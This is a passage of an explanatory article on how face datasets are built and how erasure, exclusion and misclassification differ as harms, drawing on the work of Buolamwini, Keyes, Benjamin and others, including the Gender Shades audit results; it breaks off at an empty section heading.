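# Erasure, exclusion and invisibility as harms of dataset design: the work of Keyes, Buolamwini and Benjamin

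## What is a face dataset, and who are the three authors?

A dataset is a collection of examples, usually with labels, that people use to train or test a computer system. Since the late 2010s, several researchers have argued that datasets can harm people through what they leave out. A dataset may contain few members of a group or have no category for them, or its users may report results as a single average that hides how well the system works for that group. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, Os Keyes, a researcher on data and gender, and Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist, did much to shape this argument, though they do not agree on the remedy. Their work overlaps most in face analysis, the use of software to process pictures of faces.

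### How people make a face dataset

In *About Face*, Raji and Fried (2021) surveyed 133 face datasets from 1976 to 2019 and counted about 145 million images of 17.7 million people. The smallest dataset, from 1988, has 54 images of four people, and the largest has 50 million images. One collection, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses to test face recognition systems, contains 14.4 million of the people. NIST took some of its test material from the State Department's archive of Mexican non-immigrant visas.

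The makers of a dataset usually collect images, select people, choose a label scheme (the list of categories for sorting the examples), assign the labels, filter out unsuitable items, and use the dataset. The order of these steps varies.

Researchers used to build face datasets by photographing people. The makers of FERET, a US government dataset with $6.5 million of funding, held 15 photo sessions between August 1993 and July 1996 and collected 14,126 images of 1,199 people. Later datasets took their images from the web. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), from 2007, has more than 13,000 images, which its makers collected by running software over online news articles. According to *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), nobody explicitly told the people pictured about this. Raji and Fried describe a flurry of similar datasets afterwards, with images from Google Image search, YouTube and Flickr, often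 collected without consent. Some fields still use both old and new methods. *DSAP* (2023) compares twenty datasets of facial expressions and sorts them by source into laboratory recordings, internet searches, and films and television.

Dataset builders also have to decide whose faces to include. Many choose celebrities and politicians, since pictures of them are plentiful and their age or gender is easy to look up. Karkkainen and Joo, in *FairFace* (2019), argued that public figures may be a biased sample, and that professional photographers usually take their pictures in a limited range of situations. They instead ran face detection software on a huge public collection, Yahoo's YFCC100M, and kept faces of at least 50 by 50 pixels. *Multi-Task Faces (MTF) Data Set* (2023) did use celebrities, but picked 40 for each of the 16 combinations of four ethnic groups, old or young, and male or female,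 for a total of 640 people.

Those boxes are a label scheme, and other schemes are much longer. CelebA, a large celebrity dataset, has forty yes-or-no attributes, including "chubby", "pale skin" and "attractive". Raji and Fried consider "attractive" impossible to define consistently. The usual scheme for gender has only two labels, male and female.

Labels are often assigned by workers paid by the task. In 2005 Amazon launched Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, and researchers soon relied on it heavily to label images. For FairFace, three workers judged each face, and the dataset's makers rechecked by hand the images where a model's prediction disagreed with the workers. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) took each celebrity's gender from public comments or pronouns, and skin type from the most common vote among eight raters. *Demographic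 Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) used software to guess age, gender and race wherever a dataset lacked them. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian benchmark of politicians' faces from public video, uses the race or colour people declared for themselves. The person in the picture therefore has a direct say under the Brazilian method, an indirect one when researchers go by pronouns, and none when crowd workers or software assign the labels.

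Filtering can unintentionally change the make-up of a dataset. Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) could measure this well in *SynthFaces* because they generated artificial faces and could start from almost perfect balance. They then removed images with odd colours, images in which vision-language models (AI models that take in both pictures and text) found visual faults or a mismatch with the label, and faces that were too similar. They measured balance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even split, which is the sum of *p* log(*kp*) over all categories, where *p* is each category's share and *k* is the number of categories. It equals zero when all the shares are equal.

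After filtering, this figure rose from 0.0001 to 0.12 for age, from 0.00004 to 0.0065 for race and from 0.000001 to 0.0036 for gender. Assuming natural logarithms, the gender figure corresponds to a split of roughly 54 to 46, a small shift. The shift for age is larger. The researchers attribute the rise to problem images clustering in some groups more than others. Their finished set was still far closer to even than the photographic sets, averaging 0.048 against 0.449 for FFHQ, a set of 70,000 faces from Flickr.

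Datasets of real photographs can have heavier losses. *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder* (2026), a study of face perception, gives the number of images left after the researchers prepared four datasets for training. Of CelebA's 202,599 images, 163,456 remained, about 81%. FairFace, whose makers set out to reduce racial imbalance, went from 108,501 images to 52,801, less than half. We can't tell from these totals alone whose faces were removed.

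The finished dataset is mainly used either as training data, the examples from which a system learns, or as a benchmark, a fixed test dataset on which people score and compare systems. The two should not share people, because a system can do well on faces it was trained on and badly on new ones. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) trained its models on 1.3 million images of more than 28,000 people, balanced across four ethnic groups, and tested them on other datasets. These included Racial Faces in the Wild, which has equal numbers from each group, and IJB-C, which does not.

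The make-up of a benchmark affects what a score on it means. In 2014, Facebook's DeepFace system reached 97.35% accuracy on LFW, which was close to human performance. That figure was an average over a set whose subjects, by one later count, are 77.5% male and 83.5% White.

### Four tasks that people confuse

People often use "facial recognition" to mean anything a computer does with a face. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020), a primer for non-specialists, separates the tasks by the question each is used to answer, and Raji and Fried use much the same division.

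| Task | Question | Example | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is there a face in the picture, and where? | Counting customers in a shop | Missing a face, or marking an object as one |
| Verification | Do two pictures show the same person? | Unlocking a phone | Matching two different people, or failing to match one person to themselves |
| Identification | Which person in a gallery is this, if any? | Searching police mugshots | Naming the wrong person, or missing the right one |
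| Classification | What kind of face is this? | Estimating the gender of shoppers | Choosing a category that does not fit the person |

A gallery is the set of people whose appearance the system has on file, such as the staff of an office building. If the person at the door is not in the gallery, the correct result is no match. Strictly, researchers use "face recognition" only for verification and identification, since classification does not involve anyone's identity. They call classification by gender automatic gender recognition (AGR). Buolamwini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that gender, race and ethnicity are social constructs with no universally accepted meaning, and that developers may still sort people into "male" and "female" by their own notions.

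Of the four tasks, only classification needs a list of kinds of people to run. A phone, for example, can unlock without any record of its owner's gender. A missing category therefore directly affects classification, while missing faces can affect all four tasks. Testers of the other three tasks still need categories to report errors separately for each group.

### Where a person can drop out

Dataset makers also often use detection to find the faces they collect. Counting the other steps, a person can disappear at six or more points in the process.

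1. Collection: LFW came from news stories, so someone who had never been in the news could not be in it.
2. Selection: for *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition*, the researchers took people from LFW only if it had at least two pictures of them. Their full collection had 1,660 men and 885 women.
3. Label scheme: a person who is neither a man nor a woman has no place in the 16 combinations of the Multi-Task Faces set, and nor does anyone outside its four ethnic groups.
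4. Labelling: crowd workers may choose a label that the person would reject, and that person then counts towards another group's total.
5. Filtering: if the software finds no face, the image goes. This was the practice in *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures*. Some detectors do worse on darker skin, as Buolamwini and colleagues note, so the people whom the software most often misses can vanish from the very data that would have exposed the problem. Makers can catch this if they check. The *UFPR-PEs* team saw that its automatic selection had wrongly thrown out some of the harder faces, and recovered most of them with a lower threshold.
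6. Use: a small group supplies few training examples, and in a benchmark its errors barely move the average.

### The three authors

In 2016 Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harms from AI through research and art. According to the League, when she was a graduate student at MIT, face analysis software struggled to detect her face but not those of her lighter-skinned classmates, and she finished her project wearing a white mask. She completed her master's thesis in 2017, and her best-known research came a year later. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a conference paper, tested three commercial products that classify faces by gender. She published a follow-up audit in 2019 with Inioluwa Deborah Raji, the co-author of *About Face*, and a book for general readers, *Unmasking AI*, in 2023. Her work began with a failure of detection, and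 her main experiments concern classification. She has also addressed recognition, warning in testimony to the US House of Representatives that face surveillance puts civil liberties at risk (Buolamwini, 2019). The Legal Defense Fund, a US civil rights law organisation, appointed her to its board in November 2025, according to People of Color in Tech's *Researcher Who Exposed Big Tech's AI Bias Joins Civil Rights Law Organization* (2025).

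Os Keyes, who uses "they", is a postdoctoral fellow in political science at the University of Massachusetts, Lowell, and studies data, gender and the politics of trans medicine. Their first book, *Trans Science*, which grows out of their doctoral dissertation on gender-affirming medicine, is under contract with the University of Washington Press, according to Tech Policy Press' *Os Keyes*. Keyes explains on their homepage that this research and their work on AI share an interest in how ideas of science and technology help to construct the world. Their main work on faces is *The Misgendering Machines*, a 2018 article in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction* that criticises automatic gender recognition. Of the four tasks, Keyes therefore writes about classification. Timnit Gebru, Buolamwini's co-author, connects this work to the products in *Gender Shades*, which do the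 same task, in her *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019). She adds that the task assumes gender to be largely fixed across time and cultures. Keyes is sceptical of removing bias as a goal. As a doctoral student, they told GeekWire that bias could not be completely removed from technology, and that the more important question was to whom a system and its designers are accountable.

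Ruha Benjamin received her doctorate in sociology from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2008. She is the Alexander Stewart 1886 Professor of African American Studies at Princeton University, where she has directed the Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab since 2020. She received a MacArthur Fellowship in 2024. In her main work on this subject, the book *Race After Technology*, Benjamin (2019) argues that automation can hide, speed up and deepen discrimination while it appears neutral. She calls this the "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that enforced racial segregation in the American South. Faces are only one of her examples, and her concerns there include both cameras that fail to detect dark skin and the use of identification for surveillance.

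Benjamin's recent arguments go well beyond datasets. *American scholar Ruha Benjamin on seeding a new reality with AI* (Ong, 2026) reports that she said at the Singapore Writers Festival in November 2026 that any conversation about technology has to start with society. Her example was the algorithm Britain used to predict A-level results during the pandemic, which gave students from working-class and more diverse schools lower grades than their wealthier, whiter counterparts. Benjamin also advises Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League.

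## How does being erased differ from being misclassified?

Misclassification means putting a person in the wrong category when the right one exists in the label scheme. Testers measure it with a simple fraction. For any group,

error rate = members who received a wrong label ÷ members tested.

If a test includes 200 women and the system labels 14 of them as men, its error rate for women is 7%.

To calculate this, testers need members of the group in the test set and a correct label for each member to compare with the system's output. Exclusion, a group's absence or near absence from the data, leaves few or no members to test. With none, the fraction is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. With only a few, the result is not very informative. For example, a system with a true error rate of 10% still has about a 12% chance of making no mistakes on 20 people.

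Erasure means treating a group as nonexistent or unimportant when an available alternative would not. Dataset makers can erase people by leaving them out, or by including their pictures but using a label scheme that has no category for them. In the second case, testers have no correct label to compare with a system's output, so they can't count an error.

### A test of 1,000 people

Suppose a company tests a gender classifier on pictures of 1,000 people, of whom 980 are men or women and 20 are neither. The only labels are "man" and "woman", so the classifier has no correct label for those 20. It labels 931 of the other 980 correctly. The company's accuracy figure depends on what the testers do with the 20.

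| What the testers do with the 20 | Right | Counted | Accuracy | What the results reveal about the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 931 | 980 | 95.0% | Nothing |
| Keep them, and treat their own genders as the correct labels | 931 | 1,000 | 93.1% | An error rate of 100% |
| Keep them, and have annotators label each one "man" or "woman" (here the system agrees with the annotators on 19) | 950 | 1,000 | 95.0% | Nothing, since they count as men and women |

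If the 20 people are dropped, the results have no row for the group with a 100% error rate. If they are given forced labels, the system is scored as correct on 19 people it misclassified, and its overall accuracy happens to be the same as when all 20 are dropped. If it had agreed with the annotators on all 20, its accuracy would have been 95.1%, slightly higher than if they had been dropped. Such agreement is likely because annotators and software both rely on appearance, and the software may have learned from labels that similar annotators assigned.

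Reporting errors separately for each group, known as disaggregated evaluation, does not solve this, because the breakdown can only include groups that the testers have labels for. It is still useful for comparing those groups. Suppose the 980 are half men and half women, and the system is right on 475 men and 456 women. The error rates are then 3.1% and 6.9%, so the breakdown would show that the system makes more than twice as many mistakes on women.

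### Erasure before machine learning

Researchers, particularly in trans studies, used the idea of erasure well before they applied it to datasets. Viviane Namaste wrote about it in 2000. *Truly Listen to Us*, an article on health care for nonbinary people, describes Namaste's concept as society, culture and institutions nullifying trans identities until they seem impossible.

Bauer and Hammond (2009), in *I Don't Think This Is Theoretical; This Is Our Lives*, developed the idea of erasure from focus groups with 85 trans people in Ontario, Canada. They distinguished two forms in health care. Informational erasure is a lack of knowledge about trans people and the assumption that no such knowledge exists. Institutional erasure is a lack of policies that accommodate trans people and doubt about whether anyone needs such policies. Each makes the other worse, and staff come to see every trans patient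 as an anomaly. Patients then often have to make up for what the system lacks. Bauer and Hammond called the underlying assumption that people are not trans "cisnormativity".

Focus groups can show how this happens to people but not how often. Participants in a later study, *The complexities of trans women's access to healthcare in South Africa*, described something similar in public hospitals and clinics, where managers and medical staff lacked knowledge of trans patients' needs.

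The same loop could arise with data. A hospital whose forms offer only "male" and "female" will have no count of its nonbinary patients, so its managers may see no reason to change the forms.

In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied classification systems such as the international list of diseases and the race categories of apartheid South Africa. They argued that every category favours some point of view and silences another. They thought this was inescapable and called it "not bad, but dangerous", because choosing a category is an ethical choice even when people don't notice they are making it.

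Star was especially interested in leftover categories, such as "other" or "none of the above". She traced this interest to her childhood in Rhode Island, where children would ask a newcomer "what are you?" and expect some mixture of Italian, French or Portuguese. When she replied that she was half Jewish and half Scottish and English, some were puzzled, and some asked whether that meant she wasn't Catholic.

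Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, describes the standard list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand, which had 77 "not elsewhere classified" groups for occupations that too few people do. Star points out that under this rule "Prime Minister" would be insignificant. She also notes that a leftover label can hide the differences between the people it covers. An "incoherent" survey response could come from someone with Alzheimer's disease, someone who speaks a minority language, or someone tired of surveys.

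People in a leftover category at least appear in the results. If the classifier in the example had a third label, "other", testers could count how many of the 20 people in that group it labeled correctly, but they would still know nothing about the differences among them.

### A definition in six parts

Many later authors used the word "erasure" loosely. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) tried to make it precise in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (natural language processing, the use of software to handle human language). They define erasure as the de-emphasis of something where we would expect to find it, compared with an alternative that would do less to continue a harmful pattern. This definition also works for pictures of faces.

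Anyone who claims that erasure has occurred must therefore specify six things. Liu and colleagues briefly mention a two-label gender classifier as a case where a more diverse set of labels would be better. The other entries in the right-hand column come from applying their definition to the same case.

| Component | What it is | Two-label gender classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what might be erased | People who are neither men nor women, and their genders |
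| Object of analysis | Where to look for the erasure | The labels that the classifier gives |
| Background conditions | Social or historical patterns that should not continue | Institutions treating these people as if they did not exist |
| Base knowledge | The information that the object should reflect | The genders of the people in the pictures |
| Alternative | A version that would do less to continue the pattern | A scheme with more genders |
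| De-emphasis | How the object falls short of the alternative | Each of these people comes out as a man or a woman |

Base knowledge is meant to rule out unreasonable complaints. If a news article never mentions someone's nationality, a summary that leaves it out has not erased it. The makers of a gender classifier could similarly argue that a photograph doesn't state anyone's gender, and that the software only reports whether a face looks more like the faces that annotators called male or female. They could conclude that the labels were never meant to reflect nonbinary identities. This is a fair point about the software, but it is hard to reconcile with selling it as a way to find out people's gender. Liu and colleagues accept that people may expect different things from the same task.

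People can also disagree about the alternative. The makers could use a longer list of genders, ask people for their gender, or stop sorting faces by gender at all. The definition requires critics to name an alternative but gives no criterion for choosing one.

Liu and colleagues think a single output can be enough to establish erasure. In one of their examples, a summary of a news article says that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting". A better version would say that police officers shot and killed him. Both sentences may be accurate, but the first obscures who did the shooting, so an output can erase something without containing a mistake. Researchers have criticised news media for often obscuring this.

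Liu and colleagues also used the six components to review nine NLP papers that define or measure erasure, which they found by keyword search. These papers rarely stated a better alternative, so Liu and colleagues often had to guess it from how the researchers had made their measurements. The papers often described background conditions vaguely, using phrases such as "existing power structures" that do not specify who has power over whom. Most looked for patterns across many outputs and gave less attention to what a single output can establish.

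These gaps make results hard to interpret. For example, researchers compared how often language models name each country with the number of English speakers there, but didn't explain why the two should match. Unless researchers say what a good result would look like, a reader can't tell whether a low number indicates erasure.

Liu and colleagues apply this definition only to what systems produce. They say that people can also cause erasure when they select or annotate training data, but they leave that to future work. Nothing in the definition prevents us from applying it to datasets, though. We can check a label scheme for erasure by reading its list of labels, without running any software.

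### Three other ways to draw the line

Several taxonomies had already treated erasure as a type of representational harm before Liu and colleagues looked for a definition. Representational harm comes from how a group is depicted or left out, rather than from its members being denied a job, loan or service.

Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, studied image tagging, in which software attaches words to pictures. They define erasure as a system's failure to correctly apply tags for a social group or for things closely tied to the group's identity. For example, a system might not tag a picture of a menorah, the Jewish candelabrum, as "menorah". They suggest that the tag might not exist, even though tags for Christian objects do. But a system that has the tag and fails to apply it would also meet their definition, so some of what they call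 erasure is ordinary misclassification.

In another example from Katzman and colleagues, a system tags a picture of women marching for the vote as "people", "walking" and "street". All three tags are correct, so nothing is misclassified. Katzman and colleagues still count this as erasure because the tags leave out that the marchers were women protesting against an injustice they suffered as women.

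They go on to describe five ways of measuring unfairness in image tagging, and argue that each can pick up erasure:

- Checking the list of tags, which might include "Bible" but not "Quran" or "Torah".
- Comparing how often tags appear. A system might give dishes from richer countries their specific names but tag dishes from poorer ones just as "food".
- Comparing accuracy between groups.
- Changing one thing in a picture, for instance adding an assistive device to see whether the tag "person" disappears.
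- Looking at which parts of a picture most affected a tag, which can reveal that the system ignored people in wheelchairs.

Only the accuracy comparison is an error rate as defined above. A tester who relies on it alone could overlook the missing "Torah" tag and the marching women.

Katzman and colleagues also warn that reducing one harm can worsen another. Removing all gender tags avoids what they call reification, treating gender as something fixed that anyone can read from a picture, but it also removes the recognition that tags can give. They suggest that the right choice depends on the use. Developers of a social media platform might remove some tags, while developers of a tool that describes pictures to blind people might decide that leaving groups out is worse than sometimes getting a tag wrong.

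Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, draw on the philosopher J. L. Austin's account of what people do by saying things. "Can you pass the salt?" is a string of words, but it is also a request, and it may lead someone to pass the salt. Corvi and colleagues make the same distinction for the outputs of language systems and locate the harm in the effect, which is to entrench a social hierarchy, a ranking of groups that gives some more power and status than others.

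On this view, a stereotyping output presents members of a group as like one another and unlike everyone else. An erasing output makes a hierarchy look simpler than it is, as in their example of a sentence denying that bisexuality is real. Their list of erasing outputs is much broader than the everyday meaning of the word, and also includes conflating two groups, playing down past persecution, refusing to accommodate people's needs and excluding people.

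A two-label gender scheme seems to fit this definition, since it presents gender as simpler than it is. Corvi and colleagues note that erasure is hard to identify because it often consists of a lack of representation, yet they illustrate every entry in their taxonomy with something a system might output. This makes the taxonomy harder to apply to a dataset with no category for a group, because the dataset contains no such example to examine.

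Corvi and colleagues also disagree with Katzman and colleagues, who think that assigning people to groups without their consent can lead to erasure and other representational harms. Corvi and colleagues think this gets the order wrong, and that people lose the chance to identify themselves as a consequence of what the system outputs. A fairly small group of researchers is involved in these debates. Hanna Wallach is an author of both the Katzman and Corvi papers, and Su Lin Blodgett is an author of both Katzman's and Liu's.

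Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, define erasure more narrowly, as giving a group the representation of another, usually dominant, group. They separate this from failing to represent a group at all. In the 1,000-person test, dropping the 20 people would be a failure to represent them, and labelling them as men and women would be erasure. The distinction is useful because different people cause the two harms and different checks would find them. You would have to compare the test set with the original collection to find dropped people, and ask the people themselves to find forced labels.

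Their own example of erasure, the lack of image labels for nonbinary people, leaves unclear which of the two has happened. If the software gives a nonbinary person no label, the group is missing, but if it labels them "woman", the group is represented as another group.

Engelmann and Susser also question whether accuracy is the right standard. They argue that groups often have no fixed boundaries, that it is unclear who has the authority to decide what misrepresents them, and that even accurate depictions can keep a group in a low position. They prefer the political philosopher Nancy Fraser's standard, which is whether people can take part in society as equals. If they are right, error rates have a more basic problem than missing data, because testers may have no settled "correct label" for some groups even after asking their members.

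Guidance for developers separates these harms less clearly than these papers do. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists erasure as a representational harm and describes it as an extreme form of stereotyping, whereas Corvi and colleagues define stereotyping as exaggerating the differences between groups and erasure as denying them. The playbook also lists a separate kind of harm, in which a system works worse for some groups, and includes under it a model that fails to acknowledge someone's identity. A developer who found that a classifier had no label for nonbinary people could reasonably file the problem under either erasure or worse performance.

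### Is erasure just a 100% error rate?

A sceptic could say that erasure is only the most extreme case of misclassification, since the results showed an error rate of 100% for the 20 people once the testers counted them properly.

Erasure and misclassification partly overlap. If software labels a woman and a nonbinary person as men, both labels are wrong, and the two people may feel much the same about it. Liu and colleagues accept that calling someone by the wrong gender can itself be a form of erasure.

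However, a 100% error rate and erasure can each occur without the other. If a system labelled every woman in a test as a man, the error rate for women would be 100%, but women would still have a category, and anyone who read the results by group would see the failure. Conversely, the tags on the picture of the women's march are all correct but leave out something important.

Erasure and misclassification also need different repairs. Better training might bring an error rate of 7% down to 1%, but it cannot change the 100% error rate for the 20 people who are neither men nor women, because the system has only two labels to choose from. Anyone could work out that figure from the list of labels before the test. To calculate it from the test results, the testers must know that these people are neither men nor women, which a dataset with two labels does not record. The sceptic's extra row is therefore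 only possible if someone has already corrected the labels in the test set.

In the philosophy article *Exclusion and Erasure*, Richardson (2023) gives a further reason to keep the ideas apart by comparing two American women's colleges. In 2013 Smith College returned an application from Calliope Wong, a trans woman, because its rules did not count her as female. Smith changed the policy after a year-long process. In 2007 Bryn Mawr's policy did not settle whether trans students could apply, and a task force later decided only that the college would look at unclear cases individually. Richardson calls the Smith case exclusion because the college considered trans women and ruled them out. He is not using the word to mean a group's absence from a dataset. He calls the Bryn Mawr case erasure because the policy gave no definite answer.

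Richardson relates this to a puzzle from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A sign bans vehicles from a park, and it is unclear whether the ban covers bicycles or roller skates. The people who wrote the rule didn't have those cases in mind. He argues that policymakers, similarly, often do not imagine that trans, nonbinary or mixed-race people exist.

When software calls a woman a man, it has chosen the wrong label from a scheme that includes the right one. A nonbinary person has no correct label to receive if the scheme offers only two. The comparison with Bryn Mawr is imperfect because a college can leave a case open, whereas a classifier with two labels will usually pick one anyway. A person whom the scheme's makers never considered therefore gets a definite label, and nobody looking at the output can tell that none of the available labels was correct.

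### Every dataset omits something

The objection that every dataset omits something is harder to answer. Face datasets generally don't record whether people are left-handed, and nobody calls this erasure. Bowker and Star concede that every category leaves some point of view out. If omission were a harm in itself, every dataset would be harmful, and accusing one of erasure wouldn't help tell good datasets from bad ones.

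I think the objection holds against some definitions. Liu and colleagues quote one survey of bias in language models that defines erasure as the "omission or invisibility" of a group's language and experiences. Read literally, that covers almost any dataset. Another definition they quote refers to a lack of "adequate" representation but doesn't specify how much is adequate.

The six-part definition handles these cases better, because omission is only one part of it. Leaving out left-handedness does not continue any serious pattern of mistreatment, so the background conditions are missing. They are also missing when the prime minister is put in a leftover category, since prime ministers already get plenty of recognition. Critics of leaving out nonbinary people can point to a long history of institutions acting as if nonbinary people did not exist, and to alternatives that would do less to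 continue that history. The target can also be an individual, as in Liu and colleagues' example of an employee whom coworkers routinely overlook and whose contribution is then missing from an automatic meeting summary.

Requiring an alternative does little to limit the accusation, because Liu and colleagues allow critics to compare a system with outputs it could not realistically produce, and someone can always imagine a better one. It seems fairer to blame dataset makers only when they could have done something better, such as adding a label, asking people how they identify, or reporting how many people they dropped. Reporting the number dropped takes almost no work, and in the 1,000-person test readers would have known that the 95.0% figure left out 20 people.

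Given this answer, people still disagree about which patterns matter and which alternative is better. Bowker and Star describe the dispute over the US government's 1997 decision to let people choose more than one race in its official statistics. Multiracial people and their families, who saw the old form as erasing people, had marched on Washington over the issue. Many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed the change as a "whitewash" that threatened to erase people by blurring distinctions important for policy.

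## What did Buolamwini find when she counted the faces in the datasets?

Buolamwini wore a white mask to finish the Aspire Mirror, an art project she built as a master's student at the MIT Media Lab. The program had to find a viewer's face in a mirror and then display something, such as an animal or a person who inspired her. In a video for the Ford Foundation (2018), she recalls that the software detected the mask flawlessly, and that she then decided to find out why it couldn't detect her face. In her TED talk, *How I'm fighting bias in algorithms*, she plays a video of the same problem, in which a webcam program detects another woman's face but not hers, so she puts on the mask.

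Buolamwini calls the underlying problem "the coded gaze", her term for the way AI systems take on the priorities and prejudices of the people who design them (MIT Media Lab, 2018). In her 2017 thesis, she writes that the designers need not intend any harm. She counts a system as discriminatory if it produces worse outcomes for some social groups than for others.

The mask episode involved one program, one face and a cheap webcam, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. To find out, Buolamwini needed test pictures that included many people with dark skin. She also switched from face detection to gender classification, because companies were selling it with growing confidence and it was easy to test.

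### Counting faces in two benchmarks

She started with two existing benchmarks. NIST released IJB-A in 2015, and its creators had tried to make it geographically diverse. It contained 500 people, all public figures, when she examined it in the spring of 2017. Adience, a 2014 benchmark for gender and age classification, consists of pictures that people uploaded to Flickr. Of its 2,284 people, 2,194 had a picture clear enough to label.

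One researcher labelled a single picture of each person using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess the risk of skin cancer. It has six types, from skin that burns very easily and never tans (type I) to skin that never burns (type VI). Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. Of the 500 people in IJB-A, 398 (79.6%) were lighter and only 22 were darker women. In Adience, 1,892 of the 2,194 people (86.2%) were lighter.

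They used skin type instead of race because people who identify as Black in the US have many different skin tones, so a benchmark could include plenty of Black people and still have few with dark skin. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time. Skin type matters for cameras too, because manufacturers often calibrate the default settings for lighter skin. Buolamwini's thesis describes an automated passport system in New Zealand that rejected a photograph of a man of Asian descent because it judged his open eyes to be closed. She argues that a test by ethnicity might have missed this problem, while a test with a range of eye shapes would have checked for it directly.

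The division between types III and IV is a weak point in the count, because a skin type estimated from a photograph can easily be off by one step. In IJB-A, 220 of the 500 people were labeled type III. If a tenth of them were really type IV, the lighter share would fall from 79.6% to 75.2%. That would still be a large majority, so the main finding would hold.

The two benchmarks were also unbalanced in different ways. Adience was 52% female but had a smaller share of darker-skinned people than IJB-A, which was only 24.6% female. Balancing a dataset on one characteristic therefore does not balance it on another. Buolamwini connects the low share of women in IJB-A to who becomes a public figure, noting that women led only 5.7% of the world's governments in January 2017.

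### A benchmark of parliamentarians

Buolamwini then made her own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. She used parliamentarians because they are public figures whose official photographs are on government websites, usually under permissive licences. She picked countries that ranked high for the share of women in parliament, starting with Rwanda, which ranked first. To get a range of skin types, she chose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden). The benchmark contains 1,270 people, 661 from Africa and 609 from Europe.

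| | IJB-A | Adience | Pilot Parliaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People labelled | 500 | 2,194 | 1,270 |
| Darker women | 4.4% | 7.4% | 21.3% |
| Darker men | 16.0% | 6.4% | 25.0% |
| Lighter women | 20.2% | 44.6% | 23.3% |
| Lighter men | 59.4% | 41.6% | 30.3% |

For the thesis, one person without training in the Fitzpatrick scale labelled the parliamentarians. For the 2018 paper, three annotators, including both authors, labelled skin type and gender, and a surgical dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The annotators judged gender from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and the photographs. The relabelling changed little. The number of darker people fell from 596 to 589, and IBM's error rate for darker women rose from 34.4% to 34.7%.

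This new set filled a gap in earlier tests. NIST had tested gender classifiers in 2015 and compared results by country of origin, but none of the countries was in Africa or the Caribbean. Another study had concluded that ethnicity made no difference, but it grouped everyone as either "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". Neither test could have shown how the software performed on dark-skinned Africans specifically.

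### The results for each group

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini tested three commercial services that developers could plug into their own programs. Two were from the US companies Microsoft and IBM, and the third, Face++, was from the Chinese company Megvii. She included Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries tended to work better on their own populations. None of the companies had disclosed what data they trained on.

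| Group | Share of test | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 44.6% | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 55.4% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker | 46.4% | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter | 53.6% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
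| Lighter men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The percentages are error rates as defined earlier. Buolamwini and Gebru call the corresponding accuracy "positive predictive value", which normally means the share of people labelled as women, for example, who are women. They seem to have swapped the names of two measures, but the numbers are what a reader would expect.

The table's 6.0% error rate for Face++ on lighter women is probably a mistake. Combined with the 0.8% rate for lighter men, it would give an error rate of about 3.1% for all lighter people, but the table has 4.7%. The totals fit a rate for lighter women of between 9% and 10%, and Buolamwini's thesis has 9.9%. This doesn't affect the comparison between darker women and lighter men.

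All three services did worst on darker women, who made up 21.3% of the people tested but between 61% and 72% of the errors. Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* reports that more than one company's error rate exceeded 40% for women with the very darkest skin. No service's error rate for lighter men exceeded 0.8%. IBM had the widest gap between its best and worst groups, at 34.4 percentage points.

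Buolamwini also reports ratios in her thesis. For example, darker women were at least 32 times as likely as lighter men to be misclassified. Such ratios are fragile because they can depend on very few errors. IBM's 0.26% error rate for lighter men corresponds to a single man, and one more mistake would have halved the ratio. Differences in percentage points are a more reliable way to compare these groups.

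Combining gender with skin type follows the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who coined "intersectionality" to describe how forms of discrimination can combine into something that neither gender nor race alone captures. The thesis applies a rule from US employment guidelines, under which a group's chance of being hired should be at least four-fifths that of a more favoured group. The published accuracy figures can be compared in the same way. By skin type alone, all three services pass, with IBM narrowly passing at 80.2%. By gender alone, only Face++ fails, at 79.3%. For darker women compared with lighter men, all three fail, at 79%, 66% and 66%. The rule was written for hiring, so this is not a legal finding, but it illustrates how much a test can miss when it looks at one characteristic at a time.

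Poor photographs could also explain the errors, since the European pictures tended to be sharper and less varied in pose than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately because its pictures were of comparable quality and its parliament had both lighter and darker members. Microsoft misclassified 23.8% of the darker women and no one else in the South African set. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of the darker women and IBM 33.1%. This makes picture quality an unlikely main cause, although the set had only about 27 lighter women for comparison. An outside audit can't settle whether the companies' training data caused the errors.

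### How an average hides a failure

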